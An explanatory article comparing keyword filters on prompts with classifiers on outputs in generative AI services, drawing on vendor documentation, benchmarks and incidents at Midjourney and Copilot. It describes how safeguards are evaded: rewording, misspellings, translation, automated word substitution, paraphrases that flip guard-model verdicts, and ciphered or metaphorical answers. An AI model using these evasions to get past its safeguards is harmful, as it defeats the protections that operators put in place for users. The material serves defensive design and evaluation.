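# Output checks and prompt keyword filters in generative models: which stops more harmful content, and why

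## What do prompt keyword filters and output checks do?

A generative model is a program that produces text, pictures, video or computer code in response to a request, called the prompt. Companies that sell access to these models forbid some uses, such as producing weapons instructions, sexual images of children or malicious software. To guard against these uses, they can screen the prompt before the model runs or use an output check, which inspects the generated material before the user receives it or as it arrives. The simplest way to screen a prompt is with a keyword filter, which blocks text containing any word or pattern on a fixed list. Most output checks today are classifiers, which are models trained to estimate whether content is harmful.

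*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys and tests defences such as prompt keyword filters and output checks for language models, and calls them guardrails. Guardrails sit outside the model and monitor and control its exchanges with users without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They exist largely because of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should stop.

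### The path of a request

*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services rents out models, checks prompts and responses. Bedrock first evaluates the prompt against every policy the operator has configured, in parallel to save time. If a policy flags the prompt, Bedrock discards the model's run and sends the user a message the operator wrote in advance. Otherwise, the model writes a response, and Bedrock evaluates that too. If the response fails, Bedrock replaces it with another prepared message or masks only the sensitive details. If it passes, Bedrock sends it to the application unchanged.

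Anyone who directly calls the OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud can tell whether an attempt was stopped at the prompt or at the output. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error, while a blocked response counts as a successful call that normally contains no text and has a field listing the content filter as the reason the output ended. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and only an error note attached to the response alerts the developer.

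Image generators use the same order of checks, with more stages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the request against policy. A second model, trained to reason about both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the image generator, including any photo the user wants to edit. It also checks the finished image before the user sees it.

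### How a keyword filter decides

A keyword filter first normalises the text, which means removing differences that should not affect matching. In *Denied words*, a help page for people who build chatbots, a list containing "crypto" also matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" because the filter ignores capitals and punctuation. It does not return partial matches, so "cryptography" passes. The operator chooses how much to normalise. In *Content filters in Guardrails*, documentation from the data-software company Cloudera, each entry has its own setting for capitals. The sample list blocks "CONFIDENTIAL" only in capitals, so the filter catches the stamp on a document but not the ordinary adjective.

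Next, the filter searches the normalised text for each entry. Entries can be words, phrases or regular expressions, which describe patterns such as "any sixteen digits in a row". The word filter described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* accepts up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each, and AWS maintains a separate list of profanities that an operator can switch on.

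When a filter finds a match, it usually blocks the text. Cloudera's filter can instead replace the matched words with asterisks. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that reports a match without changing anything, so operators can test a list before enforcing it.

A prompt keyword filter checks only whether the text contains a listed entry, without assigning a score, so it is fast and its decisions are easy to explain. It doesn't assess meaning, so a semantic paraphrase, which keeps the sense of a request but changes its words, can pass. The filter can also block harmless prompts. Cloudera's sample list blocks the phrase "act as", a common opening for jailbreaks that assign the model a role, and would also block a student's question about which metals act as catalysts.

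### How a classifier decides

A classifier reads the whole text and returns a score for each category of harm. In AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, the scores run from 0.0 to 1.0, and one sample text scores 0.8 for violence and 0.2 for hate. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the system blocks the text if any score reaches or exceeds its threshold. The sample text would be blocked for violence if both thresholds were 0.5, but would pass if both were 0.9.

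Many services put a few named settings in place of the number. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* sorts content by the classifier's confidence that it is harmful, and the names of the settings run opposite to the names of the levels:

| Filter strength | Blocks content rated harmful with | Allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | everything |
| Low | high confidence | medium, low and no confidence |
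| Medium | high or medium confidence | low and no confidence |
| High | high, medium or low confidence | no confidence only |

Microsoft's filters grade content by severity (safe, low, medium or high) rather than by confidence that it is harmful. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default threshold for both prompts and responses. A mild insult can be clearly an insult without being severe, so a confidence filter could block it while a severity filter allows it.

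When such a classifier reads the user's request to estimate whether it seeks harmful content, it is called a prompt classifier. A classifier that is itself a language model, trained or prompted to label prompts or responses as safe or harmful, is usually called a guard model. Meta's Llama Guard is a trained guard model, while Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* shows how to make one by prompting alone. The developer writes a policy in plain English and sends it, with the text to be checked, to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Gemini answers "safe" or "unsafe" and gives its reasoning, and the application stops if the answer is "unsafe". The developer can change what the guard model blocks by editing the policy. The sample policy includes the line "If you are unsure, say safe", which, like a high threshold, reduces blocking in uncertain cases.

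Guard models cost much more to run than word lists, so some services use a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one.

### The forms of an output check

The simplest output check evaluates the whole response after it is finished. Some checks take only the response as input, while others, called exchange classifiers, also take the request that led to it. Wang and colleagues describe Llama Guard as working this way.

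Chatbots, however, usually display text as the model writes it, so an output check has to work on fragments. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default synchronous mode, the service holds back each chunk until it has scanned it, which slows the display. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background. If a scan detects prohibited content, the service blocks later chunks, but the user has already received the earlier ones. The chunks can be short, since AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters.

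For pictures, the output check is an image checker, a classifier that inspects a generated picture or the frames of a generated video. Boykis (2022) describes an early one, the safety filter of the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Before the user sees a picture, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places pictures and phrases of similar meaning close together. It then compares this embedding with stored embeddings of unwanted concepts, and if one is too close, the user gets a black square. The comparison does not use the prompt. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs both the frames and transcripts of the audio through safety models.

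Checks on generated code serve several unrelated purposes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open models, lists CodeShield, a tool that detects insecure code in seven programming languages. Microsoft's optional code check compares output with public repositories, which concerns licensing more than harm. The content filters described in AWS's *Create your guardrail* can extend to comments, variable and function names, and quoted strings, where someone could hide harmful prose. A program can pass all of these checks and still do damage when run.

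### The model's own refusals

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. A trained refusal is an ordinary response that comes from the model's weights, while a guardrail is separate software that an operator can add, remove or adjust without retraining the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator that took its prompts from ChatGPT, lists ChatGPT's refusals to write certain image prompts separately from the classifiers that checked the prompts.

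Users can find it hard to tell whether a guardrail blocked something or the model refused, because, as François and colleagues point out, many chatbots answer blocked content with a standard apology that reads like a refusal. The difference matters when measuring how well a guardrail works. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model. With a prompt check, the guardrail must allow the prompt and the model must then give a harmful response. With an output check, the guardrail must allow the harmful response itself. A poor guardrail can therefore look good if the model refuses most attacks on its own.

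### Position and method

Wang and colleagues classify guardrails by the stage at which they act and the technique they use to decide, among other properties. These two properties are independent. In Bedrock, for example, the same word list can apply to prompts, responses or both, with a separate switch for each. Wang and colleagues also include a stage between prompt and output, for guardrails that read a model's internal signals while it runs. These guardrails generally need access to the model's inner workings.

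Word lists are less familiar as checks on outputs than on prompts, but ChatGPT provided a public example in late 2024. Users found that it could not write the name "David Mayer", and the chat ended abruptly when it tried, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. An account in the AI Incident Database attributes the fault to a hard-coded filter and includes OpenAI's explanation that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name and kept it out of responses. Other names, including that of the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, still caused an error after the fix. The research defence SmoothLLM also checks outputs for keywords. It collects the model's responses to several randomly altered copies of a prompt, uses a keyword detector to sort the responses into jailbroken and safe, and takes a vote.

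| | Word list | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **On the prompt** | A Bedrock word filter with only its input switch on (AWS) | Azure's classifiers, which return an error for a prompt at or above the severity threshold (Microsoft) |
| **On the output** | ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" (AI Incident Database) | Stable Diffusion's image checker (Boykis) |

The usual comparison is between a prompt keyword filter and an output classifier, the top left and bottom right cells of this table, which differ in both method and position. Suppose someone asks for a drug recipe using a street name that is missing from the keyword list. The filter passes the request, the model complies, and the output classifier stops the answer. If the answer named the chemicals openly, a keyword list applied to the output might have stopped it too. If the classifier recognised the subject from context,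 it might also have stopped the request. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the result alone. To find out, a tester has to change one thing at a time, either by moving one classifier from prompts to responses or by replacing the list with a classifier in the same position.

### Measuring a check

Tests of these systems often use three rates. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that a check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that end with harmful content reaching the user, so it measures the whole system, including the model.

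For example, a test set might contain 100 attacks and 900 ordinary questions. If a prompt check flags 80 of the attacks and 18 of the ordinary questions, its true-positive rate is 80% (80/100) and its false-positive rate is 2% (18/900). The other 20 attacks reach the model, which refuses 14 and answers 6 with harmful content, so the attack success rate is 6% (6/100). If a more compliant model answered 18 of the 20, the attack success rate would be 18% with the same check. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also report the percentage of attacks that get past the guardrail, whether or not the model refuses them, which is 20% in this example.

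If an output check replaces the prompt check, all 100 attacks reach the first model, which at the same rate of compliance gives 30 harmful responses. If the output check flags 24 of them, its true-positive rate is again 80%, and 6 harmful responses again get through. But this 80% is a share of the 30 harmful responses, while the earlier 80% was a share of the 100 harmful prompts. The two rates led to the same attack success rate only because the example assumes that attacks that get past the prompt check are no more likely than the others to get a harmful response from the model. Real attacks may not fit this assumption, since the same disguise may work on both the check and the model.

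A true-positive rate also means little without the false-positive rate. Lowering a classifier's threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either, and a check that blocked everything would score 100% on both.

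## Why does rewording defeat a keyword list?

A keyword filter checks for exact sequences of characters, even though the content rule it enforces is about meaning. Suppose an image service bans pictures of alcohol by listing "beer" and "wine". A user who asks for "a frothy amber pint" gets a picture of a beer, because the request contains neither word. Users who ask for a glass of root beer or a wine-coloured dress get an error message.

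A keyword filter checks a request for listed strings, not for its meaning, so it misses forbidden requests that contain no listed string and wrongly blocks permitted requests that contain one. Adding an entry to the list can reduce the misses but never the wrong blocks, and deleting an entry can do the reverse. The filter would avoid both errors only if every request with the forbidden meaning contained a listed string and no other request did.

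Adding words to a keyword list rarely makes it block exactly the prompts it should, because people can express a blocked meaning by combining words that are harmless on their own. "Frothy", "amber" and "pint" together suggest beer, but each has other uses, and an operator who lists "pint" also blocks a pint of milk. Listing combinations soon becomes impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields about 167 billion different sets of three, and AWS's word filter accepts only 10,000 custom entries. A user can get past the list with any wording the operator didn't foresee.

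A semantic paraphrase works only if the generator still responds to it as the user intended. Modern generators usually do, because they have learned from large amounts of text that different phrases can describe the same thing. As generators become more capable, they can interpret less direct descriptions, so a fixed keyword list covers a shrinking share of the prompts that produce the intended content.

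### Kinds of rewording

For each common kind of rewording, the table below shows a harmless example that gets "beer" past the list, the obvious repair, and a request that the repaired filter would wrongly block.

| Kind | Wording that passes | Repair | New wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "a glass of stout" | List "stout" | "a stout wooden door" |
| Description | "a frothy amber pint" | List "pint" | "a pint of milk" |
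| Misspelling | "a glass of beeer" | Allow one wrong letter | "a bear in the woods" |
| Other language | "ein Glas Bier" | List "Bier" | "a coffin on a bier" |
| Euphemism | "a cold one" | List "cold one" | "a hot tap and a cold one" |

Midjourney, an image generator, had a list of banned words in 2023, but users needed no technical knowledge to get around it. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) describes a user whose request for a "gynecological exam" failed, but who got pictures when she switched to the British spelling, "gynaecological". A British user would have got past that ban without trying to. The reporter also got a picture by replacing the banned word "abortion" with "pregnancy termination".

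Operators can make it harder to evade a keyword list by switching languages if they translate every prompt before checking it. In a master's thesis, *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, Pladet (2024) tested two image generators with sexually explicit prompts in English and Dutch. DALL·E 3, which first translates other languages into English, blocked 95% of the English prompts and 94% of the Dutch ones. Stable Diffusion blocked 58% of the English prompts and 11% of the Dutch ones, but its filter checks the image, so the gap may be partly because the model produced fewer explicit images from Dutch. Translation does not help against prompts that describe banned content in innocent words, because the words are still innocent after translation.

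### A test of prompt checks

*JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, compares a word list with nine learned checks on the same prompts for image generators. All ten take only the prompt as input, so they differ in method but are applied at the same point.

The set contains 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 3,750 harmful ones, gathered from image boards, prompt collections and platforms such as Discord and Reddit. Another 2,000 are adversarial prompts, which a program optimised to get past safety filters. According to the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*, five people labelled each item separately and the majority decided. Relabelling showed that more than a third of the prompts in I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful prompts, were safe or irrelevant.

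In the table, "harmful" covers both the ordinary harmful prompts and the adversarial ones, 5,750 in all.

| Check | Type | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | Word list | 15.6% | 1.55% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | Small trained classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| DistilBERT checker | Small trained classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa checker | Small trained classifier | 40.7% | 1.05% |
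| Azure Text Moderation | Commercial service | 32.4% | 0.24% |
| Google Text Moderation | Commercial service | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | Commercial service | 43.8% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted language model | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 90.8% | 54.8% |

The word matcher found 896 of the 5,750 harmful prompts. It classified 68.2% of all prompts correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would have scored 63.5%, because that share of the prompts was harmless. The DistilRoBERTa checker, Azure and OpenAI caught more harmful prompts than the word matcher and flagged fewer harmless ones, so they did not catch more simply by blocking more. The other learned checks caught even more harmful prompts, but flagged more harmless ones than the word matcher did.

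The table leaves out the ninth learned check, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which flagged no prompts. Its reported accuracy of 68.1% doesn't fit that result, because flagging nothing would give 63.5% on the full set. Llama Guard is designed to label conversations, so descriptions of pictures may have been the wrong input for it.

The results also vary by category. The next table shows the share of ordinary harmful prompts in each category that five of the checks caught.

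| Category | Word matcher | NSFW-Text-Classifier | Google | OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 8.1% | 64.7% | 93.2% | 11.6% | 88.4% |
| Hate | 9.6% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 51.3% | 83.0% |
| Physical harm | 20.9% | 85.6% | 87.7% | 50.3% | 92.1% |
| Sexual | 30.5% | 86.9% | 71.4% | 69.7% | 89.8% |
| Disinformation | 6.3% | 76.0% | 63.8% | 15.6% | 65.1% |
| Copyright | 11.5% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 5.1% | 56.2% |
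| Shocking | 18.3% | 63.8% | 55.4% | 15.6% | 64.8% |
| Harassment | 10.4% | 93.9% | 84.8% | 3.5% | 85.7% |
| Abuse | 47.4% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 23.9% | 97.7% |

"NSFW" stands for "not safe for work", so the list was presumably not meant to find copyright violations or disinformation. But it also missed about seven in ten sexual prompts.

Deliberate disguise explains only some of the keyword list's misses. With categories weighted by size, the list caught about 17% of the ordinary harmful prompts and about 13% of the adversarial ones. The two groups cover different mixes of subjects, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of disguise. But the list missed about five out of six ordinary prompts, even though none came from an attack program. People phrase harmful requests in many ways even when they aren't trying to avoid a filter.

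People trying to get past a keyword list can automate the search for wording that works. The supplement describes one program that replaces sensitive words with the names of innocent things that look similar, and another that learns by trial and error which words to change. A classifier may still catch reworded prompts that get past a list. The NSFW-Text-Classifier caught at least 93% of the same adversarial prompts.

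A learned check does not always beat a keyword list either. OpenAI's service caught less than the list in four of the nine categories, and Azure's caught about 17% of the ordinary harmful prompts overall, almost the same as the list. This is probably because a classifier's developers, like the author of a list, have to decide which harms to include. A classifier trained to recognise hate and sexual content won't necessarily recognise a copyrighted character.

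### What the error rates mean in real traffic

More than a third of the prompts in this benchmark are harmful, far more than most services would expect. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. At the benchmark's rates, the word matcher would catch 1,558 of them and miss 8,442. It would also wrongly block 1.55% of the 990,000 harmless prompts, or about 15,345. Only about 9% of the 16,903 prompts it blocked would be harmful.

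With 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one, even a false-positive rate of 1.55% can produce many wrong blocks. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful, about 1% of blocks would be correct. Jin and colleagues also filtered their harmless prompts, so the false-positive rate might be higher in real traffic, which includes questions about anatomy and war.

Replacing the list with a classifier does not necessarily fix this. In the same million prompts, OpenAI's service would catch 4,383 harmful ones and wrongly block about 1,386, so 76% of its blocks would be correct. The NSFW-Text-Classifier would catch 8,346 but wrongly block nearly 145,000, so about 5% of its blocks would be correct, a smaller share than the list's. Raising a classifier's threshold would reduce wrong blocks but miss more harmful prompts, while a list's operator can only add or remove entries and observe the effect.

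### Learned checks also react to words

Classifiers learn from examples, and harmful examples contain alarming words more often than harmless ones do. A classifier can therefore learn to rely partly on those words, much as a keyword list does. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* by pairing each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. A keyword list would tend to treat both requests in a pair alike because they share their most distinctive words.

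Some filters wrongly flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed over recent decades, which was paired with a harmful request for instructions on making a bomb. They also wrongly flagged a request for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party, which was paired with a request for a poem glorifying them. Xin and colleagues conclude that the filters "remain sensitive to certain word patterns", although these filters are large models that do much more than match keywords.

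Models vary widely in how often they flag a harmless request that shares vocabulary with a harmful one. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless requests and 96% of the harmful ones, so in most pairs it must have responded to more than the shared vocabulary. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged 14% of the harmless requests, and PromptGuard, a small Meta model trained to spot jailbreaks, flagged all of them.

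If a classifier responds partly to surface wording, a paraphrase should sometimes change its verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this on six open guard models, using paraphrased responses rather than prompts. The models gave each text a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 separating unsafe from safe. One model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Both are polite refusals, but the word "unsafe" may have lowered the second one's score.

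For the main test, a language model paraphrased each response several times and then discarded versions whose meaning had changed. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if at least one paraphrase received the opposite label from the original. Under 1% of the responses that a guard model had confidently labelled safe (a score of 0.75 or higher) flipped. Between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently labelled unsafe (0.25 or lower) flipped, depending on the model. The instability therefore mostly helps someone trying to get harmful text past the check.

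These figures overstate the risk from any single paraphrase, because one flip among several attempts is enough to count, but an attacker who can keep trying also needs only one flip. The results for unsafe responses include round values such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that there were few responses in that group. The model that wrote and vetted the paraphrases had only 4 billion parameters, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

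Unlike a keyword list, a classifier can be trained to treat paraphrases more consistently. Pinneri and Louizos trained the guard models to give every paraphrase of a response the same target score. Using the average score as the target pushed scores upwards, towards safe, because a model can be perfectly consistent by calling everything safe. They instead based the target on how the scores were spread, and set it low when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest. This reduced the variation across paraphrases by about 58% and slightly improved accuracy on a separate test.

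The improvement carried over only partly to styles not used in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard model, the flip rate fell from 58% to 37% among confidently unsafe responses but rose from 6.5% to 10% among confidently safe ones.

### Word lists in image services

Midjourney's list shows both kinds of error in a public service. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the service rejected prompts containing "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and similar terms. The company meant the ban as a temporary way to stop users from making shocking or gory images. The Intercept found that the service also refused "speculum" and "condom" but drew a stethoscope. The service also rejected a request from someone who wanted a picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend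 who studies the organ.

The British spelling of "gynecological exam" produced images of nudity and injuries unrelated to medicine. The list blocked a cell biologist's present but allowed the type of picture it was meant to prevent. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was testing a replacement that would not rely on banned words.

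In March 2024, Microsoft added word blocks to its image generator, Copilot Designer, after one of its engineers, Shane Jones, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) lists "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a reference to cannabis, among the blocked prompts. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that a request for a picture of "a pro choice person" returned a message saying that some words "may be automatically blocked" and that this sometimes affected safe content.

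A request to draw a pro-choice person is harmless in itself, but Microsoft blocked the phrase because the generator had responded to it with disturbing pictures. The block worked around a fault in the model, and this approach works only for phrases that someone has already reported. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2024), Jones warned of harmful images appearing "despite a benign request" and gave the example of "car accident", which sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women. According to The Decoder, the generator could still produce violent crash scenes after Microsoft added the new blocks.

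Windows Central also found that the tool refused the prompt "automobile accident" but accepted "can you generate an image of an automobile accident". A simple keyword list can't explain why the rewording worked. The second prompt contains every word of the first, so a list that blocked the first would have blocked both. Some other check, or the model itself, probably produced the refusal, which shows that an odd refusal isn't always evidence of a word list.

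Both companies also penalised repeated matches. Midjourney temporarily locked out some users who tried banned words. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* quotes a Copilot warning that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. A wrongly blocked prompt could therefore contribute to a user losing access to the tool.

### Keyword libraries in China's standard

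*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard for public generative AI services by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires providers to check what users type with "keywords, classification models, and other means" and to tell users that repeated illegal input can lead to suspension. For models that run on a user's own device, it calls for technologies such as keyword libraries to review the output, with regular updates whenever the device is online.

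According to a reference annex, the library should have at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of eight political and public-order risks and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so providers can choose what most of the entries cover. They should update the library at least once a week. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated an earlier version from 2024, whose main text already had a section on the keyword library.

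A library of that size would probably block many legitimate questions if it were the only check, and the standard also limits wrong refusals. In its tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health, where sensitive words are hard to avoid. To meet both limits, a provider would probably need a filter that uses context, and the standard requires classifiers as well as keywords to screen inputs.

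### What lists still do well

Lists work best when the forbidden thing is itself a string. A company can list an unreleased product's code name to keep it out of a chatbot, and a pattern for card numbers will match every number in that format. In these cases L and M nearly coincide. Personal names are less reliable because people share them. ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name.

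Keyword lists are also fast. In Jin and colleagues' test, the word matcher took 1 millisecond per prompt, the small classifiers took 17 to 31, and Llama Guard took 1,373. This speed makes lists practical on a phone with no connection. An operator can add an entry as soon as a new slur or a leaked password starts to circulate, without collecting examples or retraining anything.

Keyword lists are also easy to audit. Anyone with access to the list can trace each block to an entry. Outsiders can learn a lot by trying words one at a time, which is how users and journalists found that the filter treated "speculum" and "stethoscope" differently. Midjourney made this easier by naming the banned word in its error message. This openness also helps people evade the filter, because they learn exactly which word to replace.

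If a keyword list is the first stage of a cascade, a natural place for it given its speed, the second check examines only the prompts that the list flags. Even a perfect classifier placed after the word matcher would therefore catch at most 15.6% of the harmful prompts in the benchmark. An operator can avoid this limit by running the list and the classifier side by side and blocking anything that either one flags, though this also blocks any harmless request that either one flags by mistake.

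## What can a check on the output see that a check on the prompt cannot?

An output check can examine what the model produced, which a prompt check has to predict. This difference would matter even if both checks interpreted language perfectly, because the same prompt can lead to harmless output on one run and harmful output on the next. Language models pick each word partly at random, and image generators usually start from random noise. No prompt check could have determined from the words "car accident" whether Copilot Designer would draw a crash or, as sometimes happened, a sexualised picture of a woman.

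### Predicting the output

Let q(x) be the probability that prompt x leads to harmful output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt check makes an error if it allows a prompt that goes on to produce harmful output, or blocks one that would have produced harmless output. Allowing x is therefore wrong with probability q, and blocking it is wrong with probability 1 − q. Even the best rule can only choose the smaller of the two, so its error rate on x is

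min(q, 1 − q).

Choosing between the two options at random doesn't help, because the error rate still lies between q and 1 − q. If the harm lies in the output itself, a perfect judge of outputs has an error rate of zero, because it blocks the harmful outputs and allows the rest.

Suppose 100 users send the same prompt, and the probability q that it produces harmful output is 0.2. If the prompt check allows it, 20 users receive harmful output. If the check blocks it, 80 users lose a harmless answer, or four for each harmful answer prevented. The best rule is to allow the prompt, which is the wrong decision for 20% of users.

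An operator may consider a harmful output much worse than a wrong block. If one harmful output is as bad as c wrong blocks, allowing the prompt is as bad as cq wrong blocks on average and blocking it is as bad as 1 − q, so the operator should block whenever q is above 1/(1 + c). With c = 9 the threshold is 0.1, and the operator should block the prompt in the example. The weighting changes which error the operator accepts, but blocking the prompt still refuses four harmless answers for each harmful one.

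For some prompts, the formula overstates how much users lose when the prompt is blocked. If the 80 harmless outputs are refusals by the model, blocking the prompt only replaces one refusal with another. Users do lose something when they wanted the harmless outputs, as they presumably did with most pictures of car accidents.

### How uncertain real prompts are

The best prompt rule makes few errors when q is close to 0 or 1, so its disadvantage depends on how many prompts have a q in between. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received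 more than one label.

These figures exaggerate the uncertainty because they count a prompt even if only one of its 20 responses was labelled differently. On average, 93.8% to 96.5% of a prompt's responses had the same label, so predicting the most common label for each prompt would have been wrong for only 3.5% to 6.2% of responses. Some of that error is noise from the judge, since two judge models agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labelled.

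Requests for copyrighted text gave the least consistent results, while requests about self-harm gave nearly the same result every time. Prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" had slightly more consistent results than others, which Larsen attributes to confident refusals. If so, a keyword list blocks some prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

Prompts that rarely produce harmful output cause a different problem. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts had a probability of doing so that was below 1% but above zero. If a service receives 1,000 prompts that each have a 0.1% chance of producing harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Allowing any one of these prompts is almost always the right decision, so a prompt check could prevent the rare failure only by blocking them all, and users would lose about 999 harmless answers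 for each harmful one. An output check can block only the harmful answer, after the model has generated it.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which removes part of the uncertainty about how harmful the answer will be. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that holding the reasoning fixed cut the standard deviation of a prompt's harm scores roughly in half in two of four models, from 0.212 to 0.108 and from 0.230 to 0.118. A check that reads the reasoning therefore has less uncertainty to deal with than one that reads only the prompt.

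An operator could also remove the randomness, making q either 0 or 1, but the prompt check would still have to determine which. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that when a prompt contains program-like instructions, running the model may be the only way to learn the outcome. A prompt check that ran the model to find out would be an output check.

### When the judge makes mistakes

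Real output checks make mistakes. Suppose a share q of the outputs for prompt x are harmful. If a check misses a share m of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, its error rate on x is qm + (1 − q)f. The table compares a prompt rule that uses the exact value of q with a check that catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| q | Best prompt rule | Error of that rule | Error of the output check |
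|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Allow | 1% | 2.2% |
| 20% | Allow | 20% | 5.6% |
| 50% | Either | 50% | 11% |
| 90% | Block | 10% | 18.2% |

This output check makes fewer errors than the ideal prompt rule when q is between about 2.4% and 83%. Outside that range it makes more. On ordinary traffic, where most prompts have a q near zero, it could therefore make more errors than having no check, although it would let through far less harm.

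The comparison favours the prompt rule because it assumes the rule knows q, which no real prompt check does. An exchange classifier, which takes both the prompt and the response as input, can in principle match any prompt check by ignoring the response. A trained classifier may not achieve this, since longer text gives it more chances to make an error.

### What an attacker can disguise

An attacker can reword a prompt in any way that the model still interprets correctly, but disguising the output too much would make it useless to the attacker. The phrase "pregnancy termination" got past Midjourney's word list, but it did not hide the contents of the picture from an image checker.

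Repeated attempts work better against a prompt check than against an output check. If a prompt check allows a prompt that produces harmful output 20% of the time, an attacker who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful output. An output check that misses a fifth of harmful outputs reduces this to about 34% if its misses are independent, but they may not be, since outputs from the same prompt resemble one another.

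Harmful text is easier to disguise from an output check than a harmful picture, because an attacker can ask for an answer in code and decode it later. Glukhov and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that the model can apply any reversible encoding to its output, and that a check must treat encoded forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it. Any permitted text could then be a forbidden text in code, so a check that doesn't know which encodings the user knows must forbid everything or nothing.

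The theorem allows for very convenient encodings, such as a code in which "the cat is asleep" stands for a page of instructions. That code would defeat any check that reads only the output, but the user would need a codebook that already contained the page. An attacker who doesn't know the answer in advance needs a general method, such as a cipher, and simple ciphers produce gibberish that a check can block. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that models make mistakes when they transform text, though tools such as code interpreters can help.

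The attacker must also tell the model how to disguise the answer, usually in the same conversation. Researchers at Anthropic saw attackers get past a classifier that read only outputs by having the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words or write in metaphors. A response that looks harmless alone can be plainly harmful when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate prompt and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request. Disguise also tends to make answers worse, although *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

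### Harm that the output does not show

The meaning of an output can depend on the request, even when nobody has disguised the output. For example, "Yes, the second one would work" may be advice about paint or about poison. A check that reads only the response can't distinguish the two, but an exchange classifier can because it also reads the request.

The user's purpose may not appear in either the prompt or the output. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person could be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives, and the correct answer is the same in each case. When users do state their purpose, the prompt reveals more than the output. If someone writes that they plan to attack a building and asks when it opens, the answer contains only the opening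 hours.

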